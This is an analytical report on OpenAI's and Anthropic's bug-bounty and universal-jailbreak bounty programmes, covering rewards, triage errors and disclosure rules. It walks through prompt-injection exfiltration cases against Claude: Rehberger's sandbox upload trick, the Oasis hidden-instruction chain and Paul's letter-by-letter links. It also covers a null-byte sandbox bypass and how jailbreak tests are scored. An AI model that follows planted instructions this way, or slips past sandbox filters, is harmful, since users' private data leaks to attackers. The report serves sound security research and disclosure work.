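The safety bounty pays much less than the security bounty. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, it pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems, and the report must include clear steps for reducing the harm. The security bounty paid up to $100,000 at the time, and OpenAI raised its rewards again on 2 November 2026. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the developer platform now has a base reward of up to $30,000, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that an exceptional flaw can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses.

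According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, OpenAI multiplies the base reward by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, and adds a loyalty bonus for regular contributors. OpenAI's example of the maximum is $171,925 on a base of $100,000, which implies that the loyalty bonus multiplies the reward by another 1.15. OpenAI hasn't said that anyone has earned this amount.

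Rerouting a report can therefore change the researcher's reward. Suppose a planted email makes an agent send a user's files to a stranger. If OpenAI's staff trace this to a missing permission check, it could qualify as a critical security flaw. If they trace it to the model following the planted text, the safety bounty's lower maximum would apply, even though the user has lost the same files. Google avoids this problem by having one panel pay whichever of the two possible rewards is higher. OpenAI did not promise this when it launched the safety bounty.

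### Plausible harm and a discrete remedy

OpenAI applies different tests to different parts of the safety bounty, and a report of harmful agent behavior that isn't on OpenAI's list must show "plausible and material harm". OpenAI's announcement didn't define "plausible" or "material", but a natural reading is that the situation could realistically arise and that someone would lose something that matters. A report of an agent paying a forged invoice after reading an ordinary email would meet this test, but a report of one drafting a rude reply for its user to review probably wouldn't, because the user can delete the draft.

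The exclusions OpenAI lists fit this reading. It doesn't pay for a jailbreak that produces rude language or information anyone could easily find with a search engine. The harder cases involve harm that depends on several people's choices, such as when an agent gives a stalker someone's home address. OpenAI's staff have to judge how likely the next step toward harm is, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree.

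A flaw that fits none of the listed categories may still earn a reward if it opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This means OpenAI must be able to reduce the harm with a specific change, such as requiring the user to confirm before an agent sends money. A general goal, such as making the model harder to manipulate, would not qualify.

With this test, OpenAI partly relaxes its original objection that it can't fix model safety issues directly. It still holds this view of most jailbreaks, but under the new programme it accepts that some failures in a model's behaviour can be fixed by a specific change to the product around the model.

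The requirement protects OpenAI from paying for problems it can't fix, and it makes a report easier to hand to an engineer. It also puts some of the repair work on an outsider who can't see the code. A researcher can show that an agent obeys a planted instruction without knowing whether the best fix is a filter, a permission check or more training. Because the requirement doesn't take danger into account, it can exclude a serious flaw with no obvious remedy and admit a smaller one that is easy to fix, even though OpenAI may have more need to know about the serious one.

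### The 50% rule

OpenAI requires attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent to be reproducible at least half the time. It doesn't specify the number of attempts, and a few attempts give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works.

Suppose an analyst tries each attack ten times and accepts it if at least five attempts succeed. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes is C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of ten. Adding the results for *k* from 5 to 10 gives the chance that the analyst accepts the attack. The last column of the table shows how many of a million agents each attack would hijack if each agent read the planted text once.

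| True success rate | Chance of passing a ten-attempt test | Agents hijacked per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 100,000 |
| 40% | 37% | 400,000 |
| 50% | 62% | 500,000 |
| 60% | 83% | 600,000 |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 900,000 |

The analyst would wrongly accept more than a third of attacks with a 40% success rate and wrongly reject one in six of those with a 60% rate. A hundred attempts would reduce these errors to about 3% and 2% but take ten times as long.

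An attack that works 10% of the time almost never passes the 50% rule, yet it could do enormous damage if the attacker put the text on a popular website. An attack that works 60% of the time, but only on an unusual type of file, would hijack 600 agents if a thousand opened such a file. The total harm depends on the success rate, the number of agents exposed and the damage each hijack causes, but the 50% rule measures only the success rate.

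An attacker can also send several emails. If each planted email has an independent 10% chance of hijacking the agent, seven emails have a 52% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). The attempts aren't fully independent, since an agent that ignores one email may ignore similar ones for the same reason. But emails are almost free to send, and the attacker can vary the wording. It is unclear whether OpenAI would judge the seven emails together, as one attack that passes, or separately, in which case each would fail.

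The rule makes more sense as a way to save analysts' time. If an attack works 50% of the time, an analyst needs five attempts for a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 10% of the time, the analyst needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance. Each attempt may require resetting a test account and waiting for an agent to finish its task. Without a threshold, a researcher could submit dozens of planted texts that each work occasionally, and someone at OpenAI would have to measure how often each one works.

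A minimum success rate is a reasonable basis for deciding which reports to pay for, but not for deciding which flaws are dangerous. An attack that empties a mailbox one time in ten deserves more attention than one that reliably makes an agent reply in the wrong language, so OpenAI could accept a lower success rate when the possible harm is severe.

### Parameter Labs and the shared-link flaw

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by sending a link. In October 2026 the security firm Parameter Labs found that an attacker could use such a link to take over the session of a person who opened it while logged in. The attacker could then read that person's private conversations and act through their account.

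Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, based on Parameter's own report:

| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 | Parameter reports the flaw through the bug bounty |
| 21 | OpenAI, having reproduced the flaw, raises its rating from P2 to P1 |
| 26 | OpenAI fixes the web version of ChatGPT |
| 28 | Parameter publishes its findings |
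| 31 | The makers of the component at fault release a safer version |

RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT мог слить приватные чаты через одну ссылку* gives the same dates for the report, the higher rating and the fix. OpenAI took eight days to fix the flaw, and Parameter waited two more days before publishing. OpenAI paid the researchers $5,000.

This was a conventional web security flaw in an AI product. It came from how the page handled material in the shared conversation, so OpenAI didn't need to retrain a model or measure how often it followed an instruction.

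Parameter tested the attack only between accounts it controlled, and said it found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real users. Menow's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* points out that the danger came from opening someone else's link. Some coverage advised readers to review the conversations they had shared, which is sensible for privacy but wouldn't have protected them from this attack.

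Publishing the details of a flaw can put other websites at risk even after the company that received the report has fixed it. This flaw involved MathLive, a software library for entering formulas that other websites can also use. Parameter published the details after OpenAI's fix but three days before MathLive changed its default settings. Other sites that relied on the old settings may have been exposed during those three days.

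### Hacktron and the employee accounts

Three researchers at another security firm, Hacktron, got further into OpenAI's systems. They combined a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software behind OpenAI's public help forum, with a weakness in OpenAI's login system to take control of several employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. One of the Codex accounts was connected to OpenAI's code on GitHub, a site where developers store and review software, and the researchers used that account to reach a private repository.

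Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* dates the breach to 25 July 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers reached the repository less than 72 hours after they first looked. They proved their access with a harmless pull request, a proposed change that other developers can review, and then stopped. They reported the flaws to OpenAI and Discourse.

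OpenAI fixed its part of the problem in about 14 hours. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* said the company limited what the forum's sign-in tokens could do and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. A token is data that a website accepts as proof that someone has logged in. The repair was quick because OpenAI could disconnect the forum from its other services without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI paid $6,500 on 1 September, and Hacktron published its account on 18 September.

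The researchers used Claude, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to turn the forum flaw into a working attack. According to CNA, Claude Opus 4.8 had trouble making the attack reliable, but Opus 5 produced a working version in about three hours. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers used a version of Claude with looser restrictions for authorised security researchers, and carried out the rest of the attack by hand. If Claude saves other researchers as much time, companies will receive more reports that include a working attack. These reports are easier to confirm, but producing them also brings more outsiders into systems that hold other people's data.

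### How far a researcher may go to prove impact

Hacktron did not clearly follow the bounty's rules. The older version required researchers to use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorised otherwise, stay within scope, and stop when they encountered other people's data. Hacktron entered employees' accounts and a private repository. It also started from Discourse, which was outside the bounty's scope according to India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*. OpenAI also can't give permission on behalf of another company. OpenAI still thanked and paid the researchers.

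There is a good argument for following the flaw from the public help forum to employees' accounts, as the researchers did. A flaw in a help forum sounds minor, and an analyst could have closed the report because the software belonged to someone else. The researchers could show that the forum put OpenAI's code at risk only by following the path to those accounts. Companies ask for this kind of evidence, and OpenAI's November changes include a 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration.

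The argument against such testing is that a company can't immediately tell a careful researcher from a thief. Hacktron says it neither studied nor downloaded OpenAI's source code, but OpenAI would have had to check its logs to be sure. The employees hadn't agreed to let anyone into their accounts. A researcher who makes a mistake during such a test can also expose or damage the data the bounty is meant to protect.

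Where possible, it is better to attack a test account, as Parameter did. Hacktron's researchers could have stopped once they saw that a forum token might open an employee's account, and asked OpenAI to set up a dummy employee account for the next step. That would have preserved most of the evidence, but it relies on OpenAI answering quickly. A researcher who expects a two-week wait or a dismissive reply has more reason to keep going.

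If a researcher does enter a live system, a pull request like this one is a good form of proof. OpenAI could find it in its own records, and making it did not require reading private code. Copying a thousand customer records would prove no more about the flaw and would do real harm.

### Whether the rewards matched the risk

OpenAI said that Hacktron's award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". On this view, the company pays for its own mistake, a forum token that gave too much access. The policy has some logic, because paying for every flaw in its suppliers' software would make OpenAI bear the cost of securing products it doesn't make and might encourage people to attack companies that hadn't agreed to be tested.

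But $6,500 still looks low for a path to employees' accounts and private code. An attacker doesn't care which company wrote the software along the way, and the damage would have fallen on OpenAI and its users. The weakness on OpenAI's side also allowed the compromise to spread from the forum to the company itself.

Infobae reports that the software developer Simon Willison also thought Parameter's $5,000 might be low, and Punto Informatico describes OpenAI's earlier rewards as fairly low compared with those of its competitors. The strongest evidence that they were low is OpenAI's own increase. On 2 November, five days after Parameter published, the company said that the reward for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, for example, would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The new base reward is $30,000, six times what Parameter received. The $51,577 figure includes all three bonuses, so a first-time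 reporter without the loyalty bonus would earn less.

OpenAI also promised to top up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days if they would have been higher under the new scale. Going by the dates, Parameter's award should qualify, but Hacktron's, paid two months earlier, doesn't.

Low rewards matter less to security firms such as Hacktron and Parameter, because breaking into a famous company's products is good advertising for them. A researcher working alone may get little from the publicity and may decide to work on another company's bounty instead.

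### Slow replies and wrongly closed reports

OpenAI handled both reports quickly, but they are weak evidence of how it handles a typical one. If it mishandled one valid report in five, two chosen at random would still both be handled well 64% of the time. These two also weren't chosen at random. They reached the news because they were serious, experienced firms had documented them well, and OpenAI had finished the repairs. Neither required a change to a model, so we can infer little from them about how long OpenAI takes to mitigate a prompt injection.

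Other researchers have had worse experiences. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, first told OpenAI in April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak a conversation by loading an image from an attacker's server. The email in the first section's example was leaked the same way. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*, he sent a fuller demonstration on 13 November, and OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable". He published his findings after two follow-ups went unanswered.

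OpenAI then added a check on image addresses, but it sometimes let unknown addresses through and didn't yet protect the iPhone app. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger says that in October 2024 he reported further ways around OpenAI's address checks. This flaw had a discrete fix, but OpenAI applied it late and incompletely.

The security company Tenable had trouble reporting its finding that attackers could compromise the memories ChatGPT keeps about a user by planting text in comments on popular websites. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records that it asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and received an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd. A week later OpenAI asked for the technical details of the "support ticket", and Tenable had to explain again that it wanted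 to report a security issue. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published its advisory. The delay fell over the holidays and Tenable could have used Bugcrowd, but support staff who recognised a security report could have saved a week.

Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him what looked like a stranger's medical information. He recounts in *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) that the first reviewer closed his report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. His second report was marked as a duplicate. After he filed a third, OpenAI reopened the case, said an internal review had confirmed a technical problem under "narrow conditions", rated it P1 and paid him $2,000.

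Uzonyi overstates the evidence when he writes that OpenAI confirmed the data belonged to another user. Elsewhere, he includes OpenAI's position that it had confirmed neither that nor the presence of health information. OpenAI did confirm that it fixed an underlying flaw, which shows that the first reviewer closed a valid report.

The mistake is understandable because a language model can invent a convincing medical record that, from the outside, looks just like a leaked one. Repeating the prompt doesn't settle whether the record was leaked, because a leak may depend on conditions the analyst can't recreate. Someone with access to OpenAI's records has to check whether the information belongs to a real user.

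Uzonyi recommends making that check before closing any report of this kind, and prioritizing reports with specific, consistent details such as diagnostic codes. The check is sound, but models also invent specific details, so prioritizing reports that contain them would filter out fewer false alarms than he suggests. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and many could sincerely report a data breach after it describes a person it invented. Each report would need attention from one of the few employees allowed to look at private data, a group much harder to expand than a team of analysts who repeat prompts.

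## Anthropic's bug bounty, from private to public

Anthropic opened its security bounty to everyone on 7 May 2026. Until then it had run an unpaid disclosure programme for the public and a bounty for researchers it invited, so of two people who found equally serious flaws, one could be paid and the other not. Security reports now go to a single programme on HackerOne, while reports about what Claude writes still go elsewhere. Staff have to decide which kind each report is, and in one well-documented case they got it wrong.

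### From two channels to one

When Anthropic closed its unpaid programme, it left the policy's version history on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). The first version, dated 6 August 2024, appears to be a partly completed template, and thanks researchers for helping to keep "Anthropic (VDP) and our users safe". Within a month Anthropic had replaced it with its own rules, which covered conventional flaws, such as SQL injection and misconfigured servers, and excluded adversarial testing of models and "content issues with model prompts and responses".

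Anthropic revised the rules several times after that. In February 2025 it asked anyone who found a flaw affecting several AI companies to report it to each of them. In October 2025 it began requiring reporters to confirm that the work was their own. From February 2026 it required reports to include a working demonstration, and warned that it might close unchecked reports from scanners or AI tools.

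On 7 May Anthropic posted the public bounty's rules and, less than twenty minutes later, closed the unpaid programme to new reports, though it still triages the old ones. Because Anthropic judges each report under the policy in force when it arrived, a researcher who reported a flaw on 6 May probably has no claim to a reward. Another researcher's report of the same flaw on 8 May could be rejected as a duplicate, in which case neither researcher would be paid.

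The merger makes reporting simpler, since people no longer need an invitation to be paid. It should also help the people who sort reports, because they can look for duplicates in one queue. But a reward gives more people a reason to submit, including people with weak reports, and the queue now also receives the reports that used to go to the unpaid programme.

Anthropic's published instructions give two different mailboxes for reporting jailbreaks. The security.txt file on its website links to the same HackerOne form as before, but for the rules it links to Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025). That policy, still online in June 2026, directs reports of jailbreaks to a user-safety mailbox. The bounty's rules instead give a mailbox for model bugs, which Anthropic had already adopted on HackerOne in October 2024. Unless the same people read both mailboxes, a report may need forwarding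 before anyone can act on it. Anthropic also pays for some jailbreaks through a separate programme. Researchers must apply to join it and, under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### What earns a reward

Rewards in the public bounty depend on the severity of the flaw and on whether Anthropic counts the affected system as core or non-core. The written policy from Anthropic gives only one amount, $100, for two minor cases, but it has many rules that change what a report can earn:

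| Report | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Leads only to a warning in the documentation | $100, at Anthropic's discretion |
| Another company fixes the flaw, with Anthropic coordinating | $100, at Anthropic's discretion |
| Product in beta or research preview | Non-core for the first month after release |
| Flaw in a GitHub Action (an automated task in a code repository) | Non-core unless it affects a core system |
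| Several flaws with one underlying cause | One reward |
| Same flaw as an earlier report | No reward |

The rule on new products could encourage researchers to delay their reports. Assuming core systems pay more, a researcher who finds a flaw two weeks after a product's release may earn more by waiting another two weeks to report it. Someone else might report it first, but users are exposed while she waits. OpenAI, by contrast, pays 30% extra for flaws in recent features. Anthropic may want to avoid paying full price for mistakes its own engineers are still finding, and a beta probably has many of those. Even so, outside testing is likely to be most useful in the first month.

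Some exclusions are hard to interpret. Anthropic lists "account takeovers" among the findings it doesn't reward. Read literally, that would cover a flaw like the one Parameter Labs found in ChatGPT's shared links. But Anthropic seems mainly to want to stop researchers from breaking into strangers' accounts, since the exclusion goes on to mention brute-force attacks on other people's accounts. A researcher who can take over her own second account can't tell from the wording whether Anthropic would reward the finding, so she has to guess or ask.

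The policy also has two rules for newly public flaws in other companies' software that seem to conflict. One excludes widely publicised flaws until a patch has been available for 30 days. The other offers case-by-case rewards when the patch is less than seven days old. A widely publicised flaw with a three-day-old patch seems to fall under both. The 30-day rule, like most of the exclusions, comes from the unpaid programme, so the conflict may be a side effect of the merger.

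Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command, and researchers have found ways to bypass this check. Anthropic treats these bypasses differently from other flaws. It says it is working on a more general fix and will probably close reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. This is sensible for the engineers, since patching bypasses one at a time may leave others open. But researchers can't see which bypasses the fix will cover, so they may spend a week on a report that earns no bounty.

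### What the launch figures count

When the bounty opened to the public, its HackerOne page reportedly showed $550,835 in total rewards, including $199,450 for the previous 90 days, when it received 429 reports. That 90-day period began on 6 February, so it covers the private bounty's last three months.

According to HackerOne's *Program Metrics*, the total covers a programme's whole lifetime, so 36% of it was paid in the final 90 days before the programme opened to the public. At that pace Anthropic would pay about $810,000 a year, so its bounty was already large before the public could join. SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* reports that the average HackerOne programme paid almost $42,000 in the year to June 2025, and that the 100 largest together paid $51 million, or an average of $510,000 each.

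The 429 reports include every report received, valid or not, which works out to almost five a day. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's roughly 17 a month, because OpenAI counts only reports it has rewarded. The figures also don't include how many of the 429 earned a reward. If one in ten did, the average reward was around $4,600, and if half did, it was around $930. The people sorting reports would have read nine unrewarded reports for every rewarded one in the first case, and one in the second.

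These counters are also a poor guide to how much opening the bounty to the public increased volume. Readings from before 5 August 2026 mix private and public reports. Later readings include the kind of report that used to go to the unpaid programme, so the number would rise even if Anthropic received no more reports overall. A fair comparison would add the unpaid programme's reports to the earlier figure and separate valid reports from the rest. Some companies do publish regular figures. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, reports on each of its bounties every quarter, according to its *Bug Bounty July 2025 Update* (2025).

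HackerOne also displays a response efficiency score, which is the percentage of reports for which a team didn't miss its response targets. A valid report that an analyst wrongly closes within the hour presumably still counts as on time.

### Permission to publish

Anthropic has loosened its rules on publication. Under the first version, from August 2024, researchers could not discuss any flaw, even a repaired one, without the company's consent. The next version required "prior written approval". In February 2025 Anthropic changed "approval" to "notice" and added that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

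The public bounty keeps that statement of support, but researchers must still stay silent until they have "written confirmation" from Anthropic. The company doesn't specify whether it would be confirming that the flaw exists, that the fix is out, or that the researcher may disclose the flaw.

The policy also sets no deadline for Anthropic beyond acknowledging a report within three business days. After that, Anthropic promises only its best efforts to keep the researcher informed. If it still hasn't confirmed the report three months later, nothing in its own rules allows the researcher to disclose the problem. The policy refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines, but doesn't specify which rules apply if the two conflict.

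A researcher who has waited three months for a reply can keep waiting, or she can publish and risk being sued, since Anthropic alone judges whether its safe harbour still covers her. Suing her after such a wait would be bad publicity, and there is no sign that Anthropic wants to, but she would still be relying on the company's goodwill.

An ordinary disclosure window would avoid this, but it's unclear whether Anthropic's rules allow her to set one. They require disclosures to be "unconditional" and forbid threats to disclose a flaw irresponsibly, so a nervous researcher might think any deadline is forbidden. But in the policy on its website, Anthropic asks reporters to include their plans for publication. The safest reading is that she may state a date as long as she doesn't tie it to payment.

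When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it does follow a timetable. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of 30 days before it shares details of critical and high-severity flaws, and 45 days for the rest. An AI company may have good reasons to want longer for its own products, particularly if a fix means retraining a model, but many of the reports in this bounty will concern ordinary code.

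### A data leak filed under model safety

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, the researcher whose early reports to OpenAI went badly, found a way to steal data through the sandbox where Claude runs code. Anthropic had recently let the sandbox connect to the internet, by default only to a short list of approved addresses, mostly sites where programmers download software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger noticed that the first address on the list was Anthropic's own API.

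Anyone with an Anthropic account can use that interface to upload files. To exploit this, Rehberger hid instructions in a document and had a test user ask Claude to summarise it. The instructions told Claude to fetch the user's last conversation, save it as a file in the sandbox, and upload the file with Rehberger's own API key, so that it arrived in his account. An attacker could take up to 30 megabytes per file this way and repeat the upload for more files.

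The attack worked on his first try and then stopped working. Claude began treating the key in the planted text as suspicious, and disguising the key with simple encodings didn't reliably help. He eventually padded the instructions with harmless code, such as a line that prints "Hello, world", and Claude followed them.

Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on 25 October. An hour later the report was closed as out of scope on the grounds that it was a model safety issue. He published his findings without the exact text of the attack. On 30 October he added that Anthropic now considered such leaks in scope and had blamed the closure on a "process hiccup".

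An analyst could easily make the mistake. The policy excluded adversarial testing of models and problems with "model prompts and responses", and this attack begins with a prompt injection, which is text that manipulates a model. But it ends with one customer's private conversation in another customer's account, which any security team would want to hear about. The policy didn't specify whether an attack's method or its result determined if a report was in scope.

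The choice also affects how the flaw is fixed. A model safety team would probably train Claude to resist planted instructions. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Like blocking images in the earlier email example, that would close the route without relying on the model. But whoever runs the sandbox would have to make the change, and a report filed only with the safety team might never reach them.

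Closing the report also left Rehberger with little reason to wait for a fix, so the public learned about a flaw that allowed data theft while it was still unfixed. He limited the damage by withholding the text that made the attack work.

He argues that "safety protects you from accidents" while security protects against adversaries, but AI companies don't use the words that way. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a poison recipe is an adversary, and Anthropic handles that as a safety matter. A more useful test is whether data reached someone who had no right to it, or an agent did something its user hadn't authorised. If so, the report should go to the security team, however the attacker managed it, with a copy to the people who train the model. Under this test, Rehberger's report would have gone to the security team. The test wouldn't settle every case, however. If a planted document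 makes Claude recommend a fraudulent supplier, Claude leaks no data and takes no action, but the user may still lose money.

One wrong decision, corrected within five days, may be weak evidence about Anthropic's process as a whole, but the company's written rules made the error likely and have improved only somewhat. The public bounty's policy describes the excluded issues more narrowly, as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It doesn't mention prompt injection or data leaks caused by a manipulated model, so an analyst unaware of Rehberger's report could make the same mistake again.

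### The same route in Cowork

Correctly categorizing the report did not get the flaw fixed quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a tool that automates office work with access to a user's files. The security firm PromptArmor soon found that the same method could be used to steal those files. Cowork also restricted which addresses it could contact, but Anthropic's interface was again on the approved list (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

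Apostol (2026) writes in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that the original flaw was still unfixed almost three months after Rehberger's report. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating the virtual machine that Cowork runs in.

Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending information to outsiders, and advised users to watch Claude at work and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Such monitoring is weak protection, because an upload can finish before a user understands what is happening, and people use a tool like Cowork so that they don't have to watch. Anthropic also told users to report problems by clicking the thumbs-down button, a third reporting channel besides HackerOne and the safety mailbox.

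### Three linked flaws from Oasis Security

In March 2026 the security firm Oasis published an attack on Claude.ai that used the route again. Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, describes three flaws that an attacker could link together:

1. A link to Claude.ai can open a new chat with a message already typed in. Oasis found that certain HTML tags could hide extra instructions in that message. The user saw a harmless question, but Claude also received the hidden text when the user pressed Enter.
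2. The hidden text told Claude to search the user's past conversations for sensitive material and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account, as in Rehberger's attack.
3. Anthropic's site claude.com would forward visitors to any address placed at the end of a certain link. Google checks only the site name in an advertisement's link, so an attacker could buy an advertisement that displayed claude.com and sent people to the booby-trapped chat.

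The third flaw is an open redirect, a common web flaw that an analyst might rate as minor on its own. Here it gave the attacker a convincing way to find victims. Google lets advertisers target specific email addresses. Anthropic's current bounty lets researchers put several flaws in one report when they need all of them to demonstrate the harm.

Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instructions flaw by the time Oasis published on 18 March. It was still working on the other two flaws, as TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* also reported. Luz thanks Anthropic for its cooperation, so the company probably knew when the article would appear, though he doesn't mention written permission.

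Publishing at that point was defensible, because the attack no longer worked as described without the first flaw, and users learned to be careful with links that open a ready-made chat. But each of the two remaining flaws was useful to attackers on its own. A redirect from a trusted site helps with ordinary phishing. The upload route works with any planted instruction that Claude follows, including one in a document, as Rehberger had already shown.

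It is unclear whether Anthropic has since fixed them, and neither company appears to have confirmed a fix. Oasis updated its article on 27 May, ten weeks after publication, and it still describes both as "currently being addressed". That wording may be out of date, because companies often repair flaws on their own servers without announcing it, and the update may have concerned another part of the page.

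An open redirect can usually be fixed simply by forwarding visitors only to approved addresses. The upload route may be harder to fix, because some customers probably have good reasons to use a different account's key inside the sandbox. For example, a developer might work on an employer's project from a personal subscription, and Rehberger's proposed rule would prevent that. Even so, Anthropic had known about the route for nearly five months when Oasis published. Sorting the original report wrongly had delayed the response by five days, so most of the delay came from the repair.

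### Flaws that Anthropic says it already knew about

A company's own staff may find a flaw before an outside researcher reports it. In July 2026 Ayush Paul published another way to get personal information out of Claude. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that Paul defeated a protection that let Claude open only web addresses the user had typed or a search had returned. Because of this protection, an attacker couldn't simply tell Claude to visit an address with the user's secrets in it.

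Claude could, however, follow links on a page it had opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its answers by choosing links, one letter at a time. According to Willison (2026), this revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It has since stopped Claude from following links on pages it fetches this way, the kind of specific change Rehberger had asked for in the sandbox.

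Claude Code's sandbox also restricts outgoing connections. The researcher Aonan Guan found that an attacker could get past the restriction by putting a null byte, an invisible character, in the middle of a web address. The filter approved the address because it ended in an allowed domain, such as google.com, but the computer stopped reading at the null byte and connected to the attacker's site. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, Anthropic said it had found and fixed the flaw before it received Guan's report. The fix appeared in a public code repository on 27 March 2026, and Anthropic assigned no CVE.

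SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Guan calls this a silent patch. The criticism is fair even if Anthropic found the flaw first, because Claude Code runs on customers' own computers, and those who update it by hand need to know when an update is urgent. Anthropic does publish this information for other flaws. For example, OSV's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) describes a high-severity flaw in Claude Code, lists the version that fixes it, and includes a public thank-you to the researcher who reported it through HackerOne.

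Outsiders can compare the date of the code change with the date of Guan's report, but Paul had no such record to check. Anthropic could settle most such disputes by telling the researcher the date of its internal ticket, and a small reward for an independent discovery would cost it little.

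## Bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties, but both pay for universal ones in private programmes. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers up to $35,000. Both companies choose who may take part, test each jailbreak on a fixed list of dangerous questions, and require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

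### Why breadth earns a reward

Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to many questions. If a jailbreak works for only one of them, that person will be refused at the next and have to find another jailbreak, which gives the company another chance to notice. Anthropic argues in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that when harm takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all.

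If universal jailbreaks are rare, staff can study them one at a time, which should also make them easier to sort than the many variants that Google declined to pay for.

Universal jailbreaks may not be rare in every model, however. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A company with safeguards that weak would learn more from fixing them than from opening a bounty.

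### How fixed questions settle a claim

A claim to have broken a model's safeguards can refer to anything from one rude answer to a complete weapons manual. OpenAI's biology bounty uses a narrower definition. Its GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 versions required participants to find one prompt that got the model to answer every question on a list, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The clean chat lets an analyst repeat the attempt from the same starting point. Under the moderation rule, the prompt must get past the company's monitoring as well as the model's refusals.

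The length of the list determines how much a success proves. Suppose a prompt unlocks a certain share of all the dangerous questions in a field, and the questions on the list are a random sample. If the results are independent, a prompt that unlocks a share *s* clears *n* questions with probability *s*ⁿ:

| Share of the field unlocked | Chance of clearing five questions | Chance of clearing ten |
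|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Participants can also try many prompts. If someone tries a hundred unrelated prompts, each of which works on half the questions in the field, there is a 96% chance that at least one will work on every question in a five-question test, but only a 9% chance if the test has ten questions. In practice the results aren't independent, and participants who know the questions can tune a prompt to them. A company can check for this by trying the winning prompt on questions it hasn't disclosed. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published terms mention such a check.

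A strict pass mark can also exclude dangerous jailbreaks. In a description of its safeguards, Anthropic says it is most concerned about jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate answers to "the majority of questions within a domain". A jailbreak that extracts such answers to seven questions out of ten fits that description but fails a test that requires all ten.

An expert still has to judge the answers, and biologists who can safely see such material are harder to find than analysts who can check a leaked invoice. A fixed list of questions at least lets the biologists work out in advance what a good answer to each would contain.

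### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) was the first version of the bounty and covered a ChatGPT agent that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the rewards and number of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and stopped mentioning chemistry. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the main reward.

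| Opened | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| 25 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onwards | Not stated | $50,000 |

Cutting the test from ten questions to five probably made it easier to pass by luck, unless OpenAI chose harder questions. Outsiders can't tell because the questions are secret.

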